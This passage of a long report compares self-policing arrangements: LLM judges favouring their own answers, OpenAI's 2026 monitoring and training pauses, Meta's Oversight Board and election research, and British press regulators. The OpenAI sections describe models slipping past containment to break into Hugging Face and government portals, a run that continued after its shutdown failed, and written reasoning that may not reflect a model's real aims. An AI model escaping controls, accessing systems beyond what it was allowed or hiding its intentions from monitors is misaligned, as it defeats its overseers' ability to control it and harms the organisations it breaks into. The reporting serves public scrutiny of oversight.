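GPT-5's ratio of 20 on code is less alarming because GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would have the same ratio and still make few mistakes overall. But those mistakes would mostly favour its own work, which matters a great deal if the company wants to know how its model fails. On medical advice, GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than the panel did, and across all the judges the bias moved some models' scores by up to 10 points. Pombal and colleagues note that such differences could change the ranking of leading models.

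Some of this has an innocent explanation. A model that gets a question wrong is probably also a poor judge of answers to it, and may accept any model's mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge was merely confused, it should favour both equally. They repeated four earlier studies this way, using 16 models and 9 datasets, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. In their introduction, they attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, though their abstract describes that percentage differently.

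Roytburg and colleagues still found some genuine bias. On one set of open-ended requests, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters gave 37.6% of its vote to its own inferior answers, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave to similarly poor answers from other models. The excess rose to 9.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter version and 11.9 for the 32-billion one, while the three smallest versions showed none. The researchers tested mostly older models, so their findings cannot settle what explains GPT-5's results. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persisted in their data after they controlled for question difficulty and judge quality.

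Work from 2025 had already begun to separate a judge's bias towards its own answers from the merit of those answers. A model that writes better answers should rate them more highly, so *Beyond the Surface* compares a judge's scores for its own answers with independent estimates of their quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that harmful bias was worst where the judge was bad at the task, and that letting the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this bias. Later, however, Roytburg and colleagues found limited evidence that reasoning helped, and Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference in a test of following instructions. Models may favour their own writing partly because they recognise it. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues in which models that were better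 at recognising their own writing also favoured it more.

A company can reduce the bias by taking a majority vote among models from several developers, although Pombal and colleagues found that this did not remove it entirely. The commercial conflict would remain, because the company would still choose the models, write their instructions and set the passing score. An outside examiner who used OpenAI's model to grade OpenAI's products could also bring the technical bias into an otherwise independent check.

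OpenAI now relies on models for safety monitoring as well as grading. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors monitor a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. Fortune (2026) noted research, including some from Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real aims. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in that reasoning. The studies of self-preference measured how models grade answers, so they don't establish whether a model would overlook a related model's attempt to escape, though OpenAI could test this directly.

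### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring and pausing some of its most valuable work. The pause is the best evidence that its in-house checks can override its commercial interests.

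On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring a model took about 20% as much computing power as running it. It also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. If the new monitoring system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

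The rule failed a month later, on 20 September, when a research model in training found a gap in the filtering that should have kept it offline and used that gap to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the automatic shutdown did not work and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead.

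During that pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised, Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised behaviour. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had overruled its testers' doubts.

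OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the rules that resulted from these events. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes them in detail. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no off switch. Each model must pass a safety review before staff can use it in their ordinary work, and another before public release.

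The pauses had drawbacks for OpenAI, but it also had selfish reasons to accept them. Flattery pleased customers, whereas a model that breaks into other companies' computers brings lawsuits and official investigations. The Senate was already investigating the Hugging Face break-in by late September, and OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its president was due at a White House event on AI. Computing power was also scarce. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of heavy use of the previous Astra model. If OpenAI could use idle training chips to serve customers, it would have lost less from a pause.

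The pauses were also brief and partial. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained on 1 September that the company was preparing the earlier Astra model for release even after concluding that it met the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, the highest level in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI added stronger safeguards and had launched the model by 11 September. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

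Even so, a company that cared only about its release dates would probably not have delayed GPT-6.1 Astra on its researchers' advice. That delay is better evidence of strict in-house checks than the pauses in training are, because almost any company would have had to respond to a public break-in.

### What outsiders could confirm

Outsiders could check the July break-in better than anything that followed. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, published their own reports on it, and the security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI's investigation. Hugging Face, the victim, could also examine its own systems.

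The September disclosures were harder to confirm. OpenAI said its agents had used access keys found online to obtain Census Bureau data and had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC said nobody had accessed non-public information. Transluce, an AI research group, reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. The department said it had found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases, and OpenAI had not confirmed the incident by 27 September.

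Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI for information about the pauses. It supplied the dates, the list of affected work, the estimate of the cost and the judgment that its repairs were good enough for training to resume. Nobody outside OpenAI can look at a data centre and tell whether a particular training run has stopped, whereas a government department can examine its own server for signs of a break-in. OpenAI did publish facts that embarrassed it, such as the failed shutdown. These are easier to believe than a claim of success, but they do not show what it left out.

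Under OpenAI's rules, the company itself decides whether to proceed and largely decides whether to disclose. Its *Preparedness Framework* has the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject that advice, overseen by a board committee. Any employee can propose making an incident public, but if staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Disclosure can also come late. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian portal for Medicare statistics, and the authorities did not hear about it until September.

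## Meta's Oversight Board and its control of research data

OpenAI's leaders have the final say over their own models, but Meta has given up the final say on one kind of decision. It has promised to obey its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, when the Board rules that a post on Facebook or Instagram must stay up or come down. Meta also let outside academics study how its platforms affected the 2020 US election and gave them the final say over their papers' conclusions. However, Meta paid for both arrangements, kept most of its AI business outside the Board's authority, and had its own staff handle the raw data for the election research.

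### Who pays for the Board and who picks its members

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already paid in, but it can stop adding more. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). In May 2026 the Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced a "top-up" that would keep the Board running through 2028 (*Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). The Board did not disclose the sum, but MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* put it at $13 million, citing Reuters.

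Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told the Board's members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. Meta had already cut the funding significantly in 2026 and signalled more cuts for the next two years. It was also trying to save money for AI infrastructure and moving safety work from people to automated systems, so the cuts may not be punishment for unwelcome rulings. But the members know that the company they judge will decide whether their work continues in its present form.

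Meta had the most influence over the Board's membership at the start, when, under the charter, it chose the first co-chairs and then picked the other founding members jointly with them. The Board now has 20 members (Oversight Board, 2026). One of its committees selects new members, and the trustees formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a ruling, and Meta cannot dismiss a member who votes against it. These rules protect members better than the DSA protects auditors, since X could replace FTI after a critical audit.

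### What Meta must obey

The Board's decisions on individual pieces of content bind Meta. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), for example, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician, because the video contained hate speech against refugees. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's policies and gives advisory opinions on broader questions. Meta must respond to recommendations but may reject them.

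Meta often accepts the Oversight Board's advice. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. MediaPost says Meta had implemented about 75% of those the Board issued between 2020 and 2025. Some produced measurable changes. On the Board's advice, Meta improved the notices it sends to users when it removes their posts after a government reports a breach of local law. Over a year, the share of affected users who received a notice rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

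The 75% figure counts trivial and fundamental recommendations equally. It may also depend partly on Meta's own judgment of when it has done enough. In an appendix to the same report, Meta declared a recommendation about public reporting on its account and page restrictions complete, pointing to reports it already produces for regulators.

Meta also influences what the Board considers. It refers difficult cases and policy questions to the Board, and Platformer's sources said these referrals had slowed. Users can appeal too, but Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* explained that they had been able to do so only over specific posts, not the loss of a whole account. The Board planned a trial of account-level cases for 2026.

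Meta's funding has not stopped the Board from criticising the company publicly. In October 2026, five months after the top-up, the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta's handling of elections. Meta had wrongly removed an Instagram account belonging to "No Kings", a US protest movement, and restricted advertising accounts linked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his election campaign. According to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026), the Board asked why Meta had not enrolled the accounts in Cross-Check, a programme that gives prominent users an extra human review. The Board had no power to make Meta enrol them.

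### The rules for Meta's chatbots

The Board can rule on AI-made content once somebody posts it. In late 2025 it decided its first case about an AI-manipulated celebrity endorsement, which Turner called a "notable expansion" of its remit. In March 2026 it urged Meta to label deceptive AI content better during wars. The Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* added that companies that supply both the AI tools and the platforms should help slow the spread of such material, which their "engagement-driven business model" helped to sustain.

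A private conversation with Meta's own chatbot produces no public post for another user to report, and no decision by Meta about a post that anyone could appeal. In August 2025 Reuters revealed Meta's rules for these conversations, a 200-page internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" that defined acceptable outputs for the people building and training Meta's AI products. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* quoted a passage allowing a chatbot "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to Global News's version of the Reuters story, the rules also allowed chatbots to give false medical information and help a user argue that Black people are "dumber than white people".

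Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. In a letter to the company, US senator Ed Markey noted that Meta now called the passage an error. If it was an error, several departments had reviewed and approved it. The document described the limits of acceptable behaviour rather than an ideal, so it does not show how often Meta's chatbots spoke to children in this way.

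Meta could have asked the Board for an advisory opinion on these rules, as it does on other broad policies. Outsiders could hardly object to rules they had never seen, and the passage became public because Reuters obtained the document. Politicians such as Markey could only urge Meta to change its chatbots, while a court could order it to. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reported that in August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including some involving AI chatbots.

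The Board has since taken an interest in chatbots, but only as an adviser. In *What We're Working on Next*, Carozza (2026) promised to press for safeguards in the design of language models but said that the Board's "core mandate remains unchanged". In May 2026 the Board began a paper on chatbots for 13- to 17-year-olds. *Governing Chatbots for 13* (Oversight Board, 2026) describes the paper as guidance for the whole industry and gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples, without mentioning Meta AI. Other developers would have to agree before the Board could judge their products. *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reported that none had publicly shown interest, although Carozza had described "really preliminary" talks with some AI companies.

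### The 2020 election studies

In spring 2020, Meta began planning a large research project with outside academics on how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Two professors, Talia Stroud (University of Texas at Austin) and Joshua Tucker (New York University), led the academics and chose 15 colleagues to join them. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academics proposed the questions and study designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. The lead academic authors had the final say over the papers, and Meta could not block a result it disliked. Meta covered the research costs, but the academics took no pay from the company. Meta employees ran the analyses on the raw user data, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*.

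Meta advertised the studies to 14.6 million Facebook users, and 193,880 agreed to take part, according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The researchers divided participants among several experiments. Three of these changed people's feeds for three months, from late September to late December 2020:

- Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. For about half of them, Facebook showed fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts made up 36.2% of what this group saw, against 53.7% for the control group.
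- Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half.
- Another experiment removed posts that other users had reshared. People saw less political news and knew less about the news.

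None of the three changes significantly reduced political polarization. Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of their eight main measures of political attitudes, and ruled out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, which is small. In another experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, researchers paid some participants to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election. The effects on polarization were again close to zero. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, which tested a feed without political ads, found the same.

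These results are strong evidence about a few months in one election, but much weaker evidence about how years of social media use had already affected people's opinions. Nyhan and colleagues also point out that they reduced like-minded content, for ethical reasons, and that increasing it might have had a larger effect.

Meta drew a broader conclusion from the experiments. Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that they added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarization. The journal Science, which had published three of the first four papers, objected to his interpretation. The academics, who had full control over the text of the papers, had persuaded Meta not to release the statement before the papers appeared, but they could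 not stop the company from giving the public its own interpretation of them.

### Independence by permission

Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's own observer. He watched 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read drafts, emails and journal reviews. In "Independence by Permission", published in Science alongside the first papers, he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but said the project should not be a model for others. Times Higher Education quoted his conclusion that "independence by permission is not independent at all".

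Wagner explained his reasons in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Control over the project was divided roughly like this:

| Decision | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Which academics took part | Stroud and Tucker, choosing from scholars with existing links to a Meta data-sharing programme |
| Which experiments to run | The academics, subject to Meta's right of refusal |
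| Who handled the raw data | Meta |
| Which papers to finish first | Both sides, with Meta guiding the discussion |
| What the papers concluded | The lead academic authors |
| How Facebook's ordinary feed worked during the study | Meta |

Social scientists normally have the data they analyse on their own computers, but the academics on this project could only check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen. They could have seen the raw data by becoming temporary Meta employees, as other academics have done, but they turned this down to avoid any financial tie to the company.

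Some of the academics also wanted to test whether new versions of the feed would make people less polarized or better informed. Meta would not allow it, so the experiments could only remove or rearrange features that Facebook already had. A null result for those changes leaves open whether a better-designed feed would have done more good.

The academics also didn't know what data Meta had. Several told the Columbia Journalism Review that the company gave them almost everything they requested. Former employees told Wagner, however, that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer more. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom and understood that it could not have them. After Science accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said that the team could have used network data, and that another team was already working with a different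 kind. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

The order of publication also suited Meta. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to find the smallest effects, and UW–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* quotes Wagner as saying that they pushed to finish those papers first. The early headlines were therefore favourable to Facebook. The academics agreed to this order, and there were also good scientific reasons for it, since the experiments were easier to analyse and more likely to interest leading journals.

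The academics gained a lot by accepting these limits. Andrew Guess, who led the study of chronological feeds, told Princeton SPIA (2023) that experiments on the platforms themselves were "the holy grail" for his field. Wagner agreed that the academics could not have done most of this work without Meta.

### The feed that changed during the experiment

In a letter published in Science in September 2024, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm around the 2020 election, meant to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. This was a problem for Guess's study in particular, because it compared the chronological feed with Facebook's usual algorithm, which was not in place for part of the experiment. Guess and colleagues did not report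 the changes in their paper.

Guess and colleagues had found that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. Using a separate Meta dataset on views of news articles, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. They concluded that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of the original result.

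A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. Suppose the changes cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% from 3 November until the experiment ended on 23 December, and had no effect on the chronological feed. Facebook's usual algorithm would have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41%. If the cut had applied throughout the experiment, the figure would have been about 22%. On either assumption, the usual algorithm still shows less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the difference is smaller than readers of the paper would have thought.

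The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Bagchi and colleagues judged news outlets by their ratings for factual accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted any post from a user with two or more reports against them. A surge of false stories after the election might also have hidden a bigger improvement in the algorithm. Nyhan and colleagues' study is probably less affected by the problem, because both of its groups used Facebook's algorithm.

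*Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, a Slashdot repost of a Wall Street Journal report, includes Meta's reply that it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing at the time. Meta and its academic partners both said that the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. If Meta did tell the academics, they share the blame for leaving the changes out, since they controlled the text. They had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but they did not tell readers that the system had changed during the study. Holden Thorp, the editor of Science, saw no need for a correction but published an editorial so that people citing the paper before the 2024 election would know of the concern.

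There is no good evidence that Meta altered its feed to influence the study, and Meta had an obvious reason to act against false claims of election fraud. Not all criticism of the project suggests that its papers were too kind to Facebook, either. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* argues that another of the first four papers was wrong to conclude that Facebook's ranking increased political segregation. But Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows when researchers are measuring its product could improve the product for just that period. They note that platforms do not register major changes to their algorithms in advance, as scientists do with their experiments.

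The academics were free to publish what they liked, but an honest description of the difference between two feeds could still mislead readers about Facebook, because Meta could change one of the feeds. They needed a record of the algorithm, and data from before and after the experiment, to notice such a change and estimate its effect. Even Bagchi and colleagues, who worked without Meta's involvement, relied on a dataset that Meta had supplied and had not updated since 2022. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that the whole field has the same weakness, because technology companies hold the information and provide much of the funding.

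Researchers can avoid some of this dependence by running experiments in users' browsers. In a study Giglietto describes in *Platform-independent experiments on social media*, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank hostile political posts in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. Tucker, who had co-led the Meta project, later argued with a colleague in *Science* that such tools are essential because partnerships with platforms are rare and hard to repeat. Researchers can use an extension without an invitation from the company, but it works on the posts the platform sends to the browser, so it cannot show why the platform chose those posts or what the platform had changed earlier.

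## British newspapers and the complaints bodies they pay for

Meta's Oversight Board depends on one company for its funding. British publishers share the cost of their complaints body, so no single newspaper should be able to control it. From 1991 to 2014 that body was the Press Complaints Commission (PCC). It was part of a self-regulatory organization (SRO), an industry-funded system that writes and enforces rules for its members. Unlike some financial SROs, the PCC did not work under a government agency.

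The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) twice investigated phone hacking at the News of the World, a Sunday tabloid owned by Rupert Murdoch's company, and both times failed to find out how widespread it was. Sir Brian Leveson, a senior judge, then led a public inquiry and set out what an independent regulator would need. Most of the national press chose a regulator that does not meet his requirements.

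### How the Press Complaints Commission worked

In 1990 Sir David Calcutt, a lawyer reporting to the government, recommended replacing the largely discredited Press Council. He gave newspapers 18 months to show that they could regulate themselves without a new law. They set up the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) in January 1991. Two years later Calcutt concluded that it had failed and called for a statutory tribunal, which the government never created.

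The Leveson Inquiry's *Self-Regulation of the Press* describes how the industry ran the Press Complaints Commission (PCC). The Press Standards Board of Finance (PressBoF), a board of newspaper and magazine executives, collected a levy from publishers. National newspapers paid 54% of it, regional papers 39% and magazines 7%. PressBoF had absolute discretion over who chaired the PCC, and a committee of editors wrote the rules. New commissioners had to promise not to change the PCC's constitution without PressBoF's permission.

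Most commissioners came from outside the press, but seven of the 17 were serving editors at the time of the first hacking report, according to Prospect's *Phone Hacking*. Editors left the room when the commission discussed their own newspapers. Lord Grade, a lay commissioner, told Leveson that editors were often the first to condemn a clear breach. Leveson didn't doubt him but described a subtler conflict in the Leveson Inquiry's *The Press Complaints Commission and its Effectiveness*. The PCC followed its own precedents, so an editor judging a rival's intrusion into someone's private life was also helping to decide what his own paper could do later.

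The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) could negotiate a correction or apology, publish a critical ruling and admonish an editor by letter. It could not impose fines or demand documents, and it never used its power to hold oral hearings. In 2010 it received just over 7,000 complaints and formally ruled on 44. It preferred to negotiate settlements, and it did not count a settled complaint as a breach of the rules. An internal memo listed 142 breaches in 2009 at two publishers alone, far more than the PCC's published statistics suggested.

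PressBoF said it had never refused the PCC extra money. Roy Greenslade, a journalism professor, told the inquiry that, as far as he knew, PressBoF had never interfered in a case. He said it did not need to, because the PCC's leaders knew who paid them. The PCC had 16 staff, and its director reported in 2010 that its funding had not risen in real terms for five years, despite a growing workload.

Publishers could also leave the Press Complaints Commission (PCC). The Daily Mirror and the Financial Times threatened to do so after critical rulings. Northern & Shell, which owned the Express and Star newspapers, left in January 2011, saying it had lost confidence in the PCC's independence. Sharing the cost among many companies had not stopped the PCC from depending on them, because a regulator with voluntary members can lose any of them by being strict.

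Newspapers had practical reasons for preferring this system to a statutory regulator. It was free to complainants and usually faster than the courts. Baroness Buscombe, who chaired the PCC from 2009 to 2011, argued that fines would have brought in lawyers and made editors less cooperative. The PCC could also ask the whole press to leave someone alone at any hour, and it made 255 such requests between January 2010 and June 2012. Gerry McCann, whose daughter Madeleine had disappeared, said the PCC quickly stopped photographers from taking pictures of his younger children.

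The industry also wanted to keep the government out of press regulation. Lord Wakeham, an earlier chair, told Leveson that newspapers had wanted someone with enough clout to "stop statutory control". The 2011 advertisement for a new chair still required a commitment to self-regulation, so PressBoF was choosing among people who already agreed with the industry about who should regulate it.

### The phone-hacking reports

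In January 2007 a court jailed Clive Goodman, the News of the World's royal editor, and Glenn Mulcaire, a private investigator, for intercepting voicemail messages. The newspaper said Goodman was the only journalist involved. The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) decided to focus on preventing a repeat. It questioned the paper's new editor, Colin Myler, who had arrived from New York only weeks before. It did not question his predecessor, Andy Coulson, saying he was no longer answerable to it because he had resigned. Yet in an earlier case it had questioned two journalists after the Daily Mirror dismissed them.

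The PCC reported in May 2007 that it had no evidence of a wider conspiracy. According to Prospect, the report did not mention that the Mail on Sunday had learned its own journalists had been hacked, a fact that contradicted the News of the World's account. Six months later the PCC's chair, Sir Christopher Meyer, told the head of PressBoF that the report had gone down well, "effectively killing the case as an issue in Westminster and Whitehall".

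In July 2009 the Guardian revealed that the News of the World's publisher had secretly paid large sums to settle hacking claims. The PCC now asked whether the newspaper had misled it two years earlier. Leveson lists four reasons it had to suspect so:

- Someone had emailed a transcript of hacked messages marked "for Neville", which did not fit the claim that only Goodman was involved.
- The publisher had paid an extraordinarily large settlement to Gordon Taylor, the head of the footballers' union.
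- The judge who sentenced Mulcaire had said that he dealt with other people at the newspaper.
- Taylor's lawyer, Mark Lewis, reported a police officer telling him that hacking was much more widespread.

The PCC weighed this against the newspaper's denials and police statements that there had been only a handful of victims. On 9 November 2009 it announced that it had found no evidence that the newspaper had materially misled it, or that hacking was continuing (Press Complaints Commission's *PCC report on phone message tapping allegations published* (2009)). It added that the Guardian's stories "did not quite live up to the dramatic billing". The Guardian replied that the PCC lacked the ability, budget or procedures to investigate, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UK watchdog clears Murdoch paper over hacking claim* (2009).

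The PCC could not make anyone answer questions or hand over records. It could have asked the newspaper for documents and told the public if the newspaper refused, but it never asked. It could also have admitted that it couldn't tell how many reporters were guilty. Because it relied on the newspaper's own answers, it would probably have reported "no evidence" whether there was one or twenty. Its report should therefore have changed nobody's mind, but David Cameron, the prime minister, told Leveson that he had relied partly on the PCC's findings when he decided to employ Coulson.

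Lack of power does not fully explain the PCC's record. In 2003 the Information Commissioner, Britain's privacy regulator, asked the PCC to condemn newspapers' use of private investigators to obtain personal data illegally. The PCC could have done this without the power to demand documents, but more than 16 months later it issued three pages of guidance that did not mention private investigators.

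The PCC withdrew its 2009 report on 6 July 2011, two days after the Guardian reported that the News of the World had hacked the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. That week Cameron said the PCC had failed and was arguably "institutionally conflicted because competing newspapers judge each other". Buscombe later said she had never been comfortable putting her name to the 2009 report (Cooper, 2012, *Buscombe "regrets" PCC phone hacking report*). In March 2012 the PCC agreed in principle to transfer its staff and assets to a new body, and it closed in 2014.

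### Leveson's tests of independence

When Leveson reported in November 2012, he still wanted publishers to organise and pay for their own regulator, but on conditions set out in the Leveson Inquiry's *Conclusions and Recommendations for Future Regulation of the Press*.

Leveson first recommended that a panel with no more than one serving editor choose the chair. The panel and chair would then choose the board. Serving editors could not sit on the board or judge complaints, but former editors could provide expertise. The industry had proposed a panel split equally between its own appointees and lay members, which Leveson rejected because it gave the industry an effective veto.

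Publishers would still fund the regulator, but under settlements lasting four or five years. The Leveson Inquiry's *Criteria for a Regulatory Solution* explains that yearly negotiations would give publishers too much influence over how the regulator enforced its rules. The board would have to certify that the budget was adequate. Leveson did not propose unlimited funding, because publishers would not join a regulator that cost too much. The regulator also could not spend fines on its ordinary running costs, since that would give it a reason to impose more.

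The regulator could investigate serious or systemic breaches on its own initiative, and its members would have to cooperate. The PCC had been forced to trust newspapers at every step. The industry's plan also included investigations, but with so many stages and appeals that Leveson doubted anyone could use them effectively.

For serious or systemic breaches, Lord Justice Leveson recommended fines of up to 1% of a publisher's turnover, with a maximum of £1 million. Editors had disliked criticism from the Press Complaints Commission, but he found that it had not deterred them. The regulator he proposed would also decide where corrections and apologies appeared and publish each title's record, so that publishers could no longer hide breaches by settling complaints quietly.

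Finally, an outside body would certify that the regulator met these tests, and check again after two years and every three years after that. Leveson wanted courts to favour members of a good regulator, so judges needed a way to distinguish such a regulator from one that merely called itself independent. He preferred Ofcom for this job, but the government gave it to the Press Recognition Panel (PRP) under a Royal Charter.

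Recognition was supposed to bring a financial advantage. A recognised regulator would offer cheap arbitration. A publisher that refused to join one could have to pay its own legal costs, and perhaps its opponent's, even after winning in court, on the grounds that it had denied its opponent a cheaper way to settle the dispute. Parliament put a version of this into section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, but ministers never brought it into force, and the Media Act 2024 repealed it. The Press Recognition Panel's *Annual Report on the Recognition System* (2025) described that year's events as a "rolling back" of Leveson's recommendations.

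### IPSO and Impress

Most large publishers joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which replaced the PCC in 2014. At its tenth anniversary, IPSO regulated 1,879 titles from 102 publishers, including 95% of national daily newspapers by circulation, the trade magazine InPublishing reported. IPSO has said on its *News & analysis* page that it does not intend to seek recognition. The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Independent and the Evening Standard stayed out and handle complaints themselves.

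Impress is the recognised alternative. It passed its latest review against the Charter's 29 criteria in June 2025, and IPSO does not meet them, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025). But most major publishers have not joined Impress, so it has little influence over the newspapers that most worried Leveson. Its funding has also raised questions, because much of the early money came from the family charity of Max Mosley, who had won a privacy case against the News of the World.

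The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026) gives these figures for IPSO:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints rejected or assessed | 7,876 | 6,524 | 6,284 |
| Complaints investigated | 364 | 307 | 364 |
| Complaints upheld | 52 | 43 | 53 |
| Standards investigations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fines | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2025 figure for investigations leaves out 191 complaints that IPSO set aside because somebody else's complaint about the same matter took the lead.

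IPSO and its critics describe these results differently. IPSO says 68% of its investigations ended favourably for the complainant. That matches the 53 complaints it upheld plus the 193 it resolved with the complainant, as a share of the 364 investigations. The PRP divides the same successes by all complaints and gets less than 4%. *Untrusted and unaccountable* (Sparkes and Chivers, 2026), written for the campaign group Hacked Off, emphasises that IPSO upheld only about 1% of them.

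Neither percentage is a good measure of how strict IPSO is. IPSO's leaves out everyone it turned away, and counts a settlement as a success even if the complainant accepted it out of exhaustion. The critics' figures count many complaints about the same few articles. The Spectator drew 469 complaints about seven articles, according to Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025* (2026). Of the complaints IPSO ruled on in 2025, it upheld 53 and rejected 62. It does rule against its biggest members, including the Telegraph, where it found 12 breaches that year.

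The two rows of zeros are harder to defend. IPSO has never opened a standards investigation or fined anyone. Perhaps no publisher has deserved either, but IPSO would have the same record if it were unwilling to investigate. In 2024 the Jewish Chronicle published a series of disputed articles about the war in Gaza by a freelance journalist. IPSO looked into them without opening a formal standards investigation, and accepted that the newspaper had acted quickly by removing the articles and apologising.

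The PRP wants publishers to join the system it oversees, so it has a stake in finding IPSO inadequate. IPSO's chair, Lord Faulks, says in its *10 years of regulated journalism* that IPSO has met Leveson's challenge and applied the rules consistently. But publishers still help decide IPSO's procedures. InPublishing reported that they had voted to approve a change reducing IPSO's work on complaints that show no possible breach.

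### Free speech, for newspapers and for chatbots

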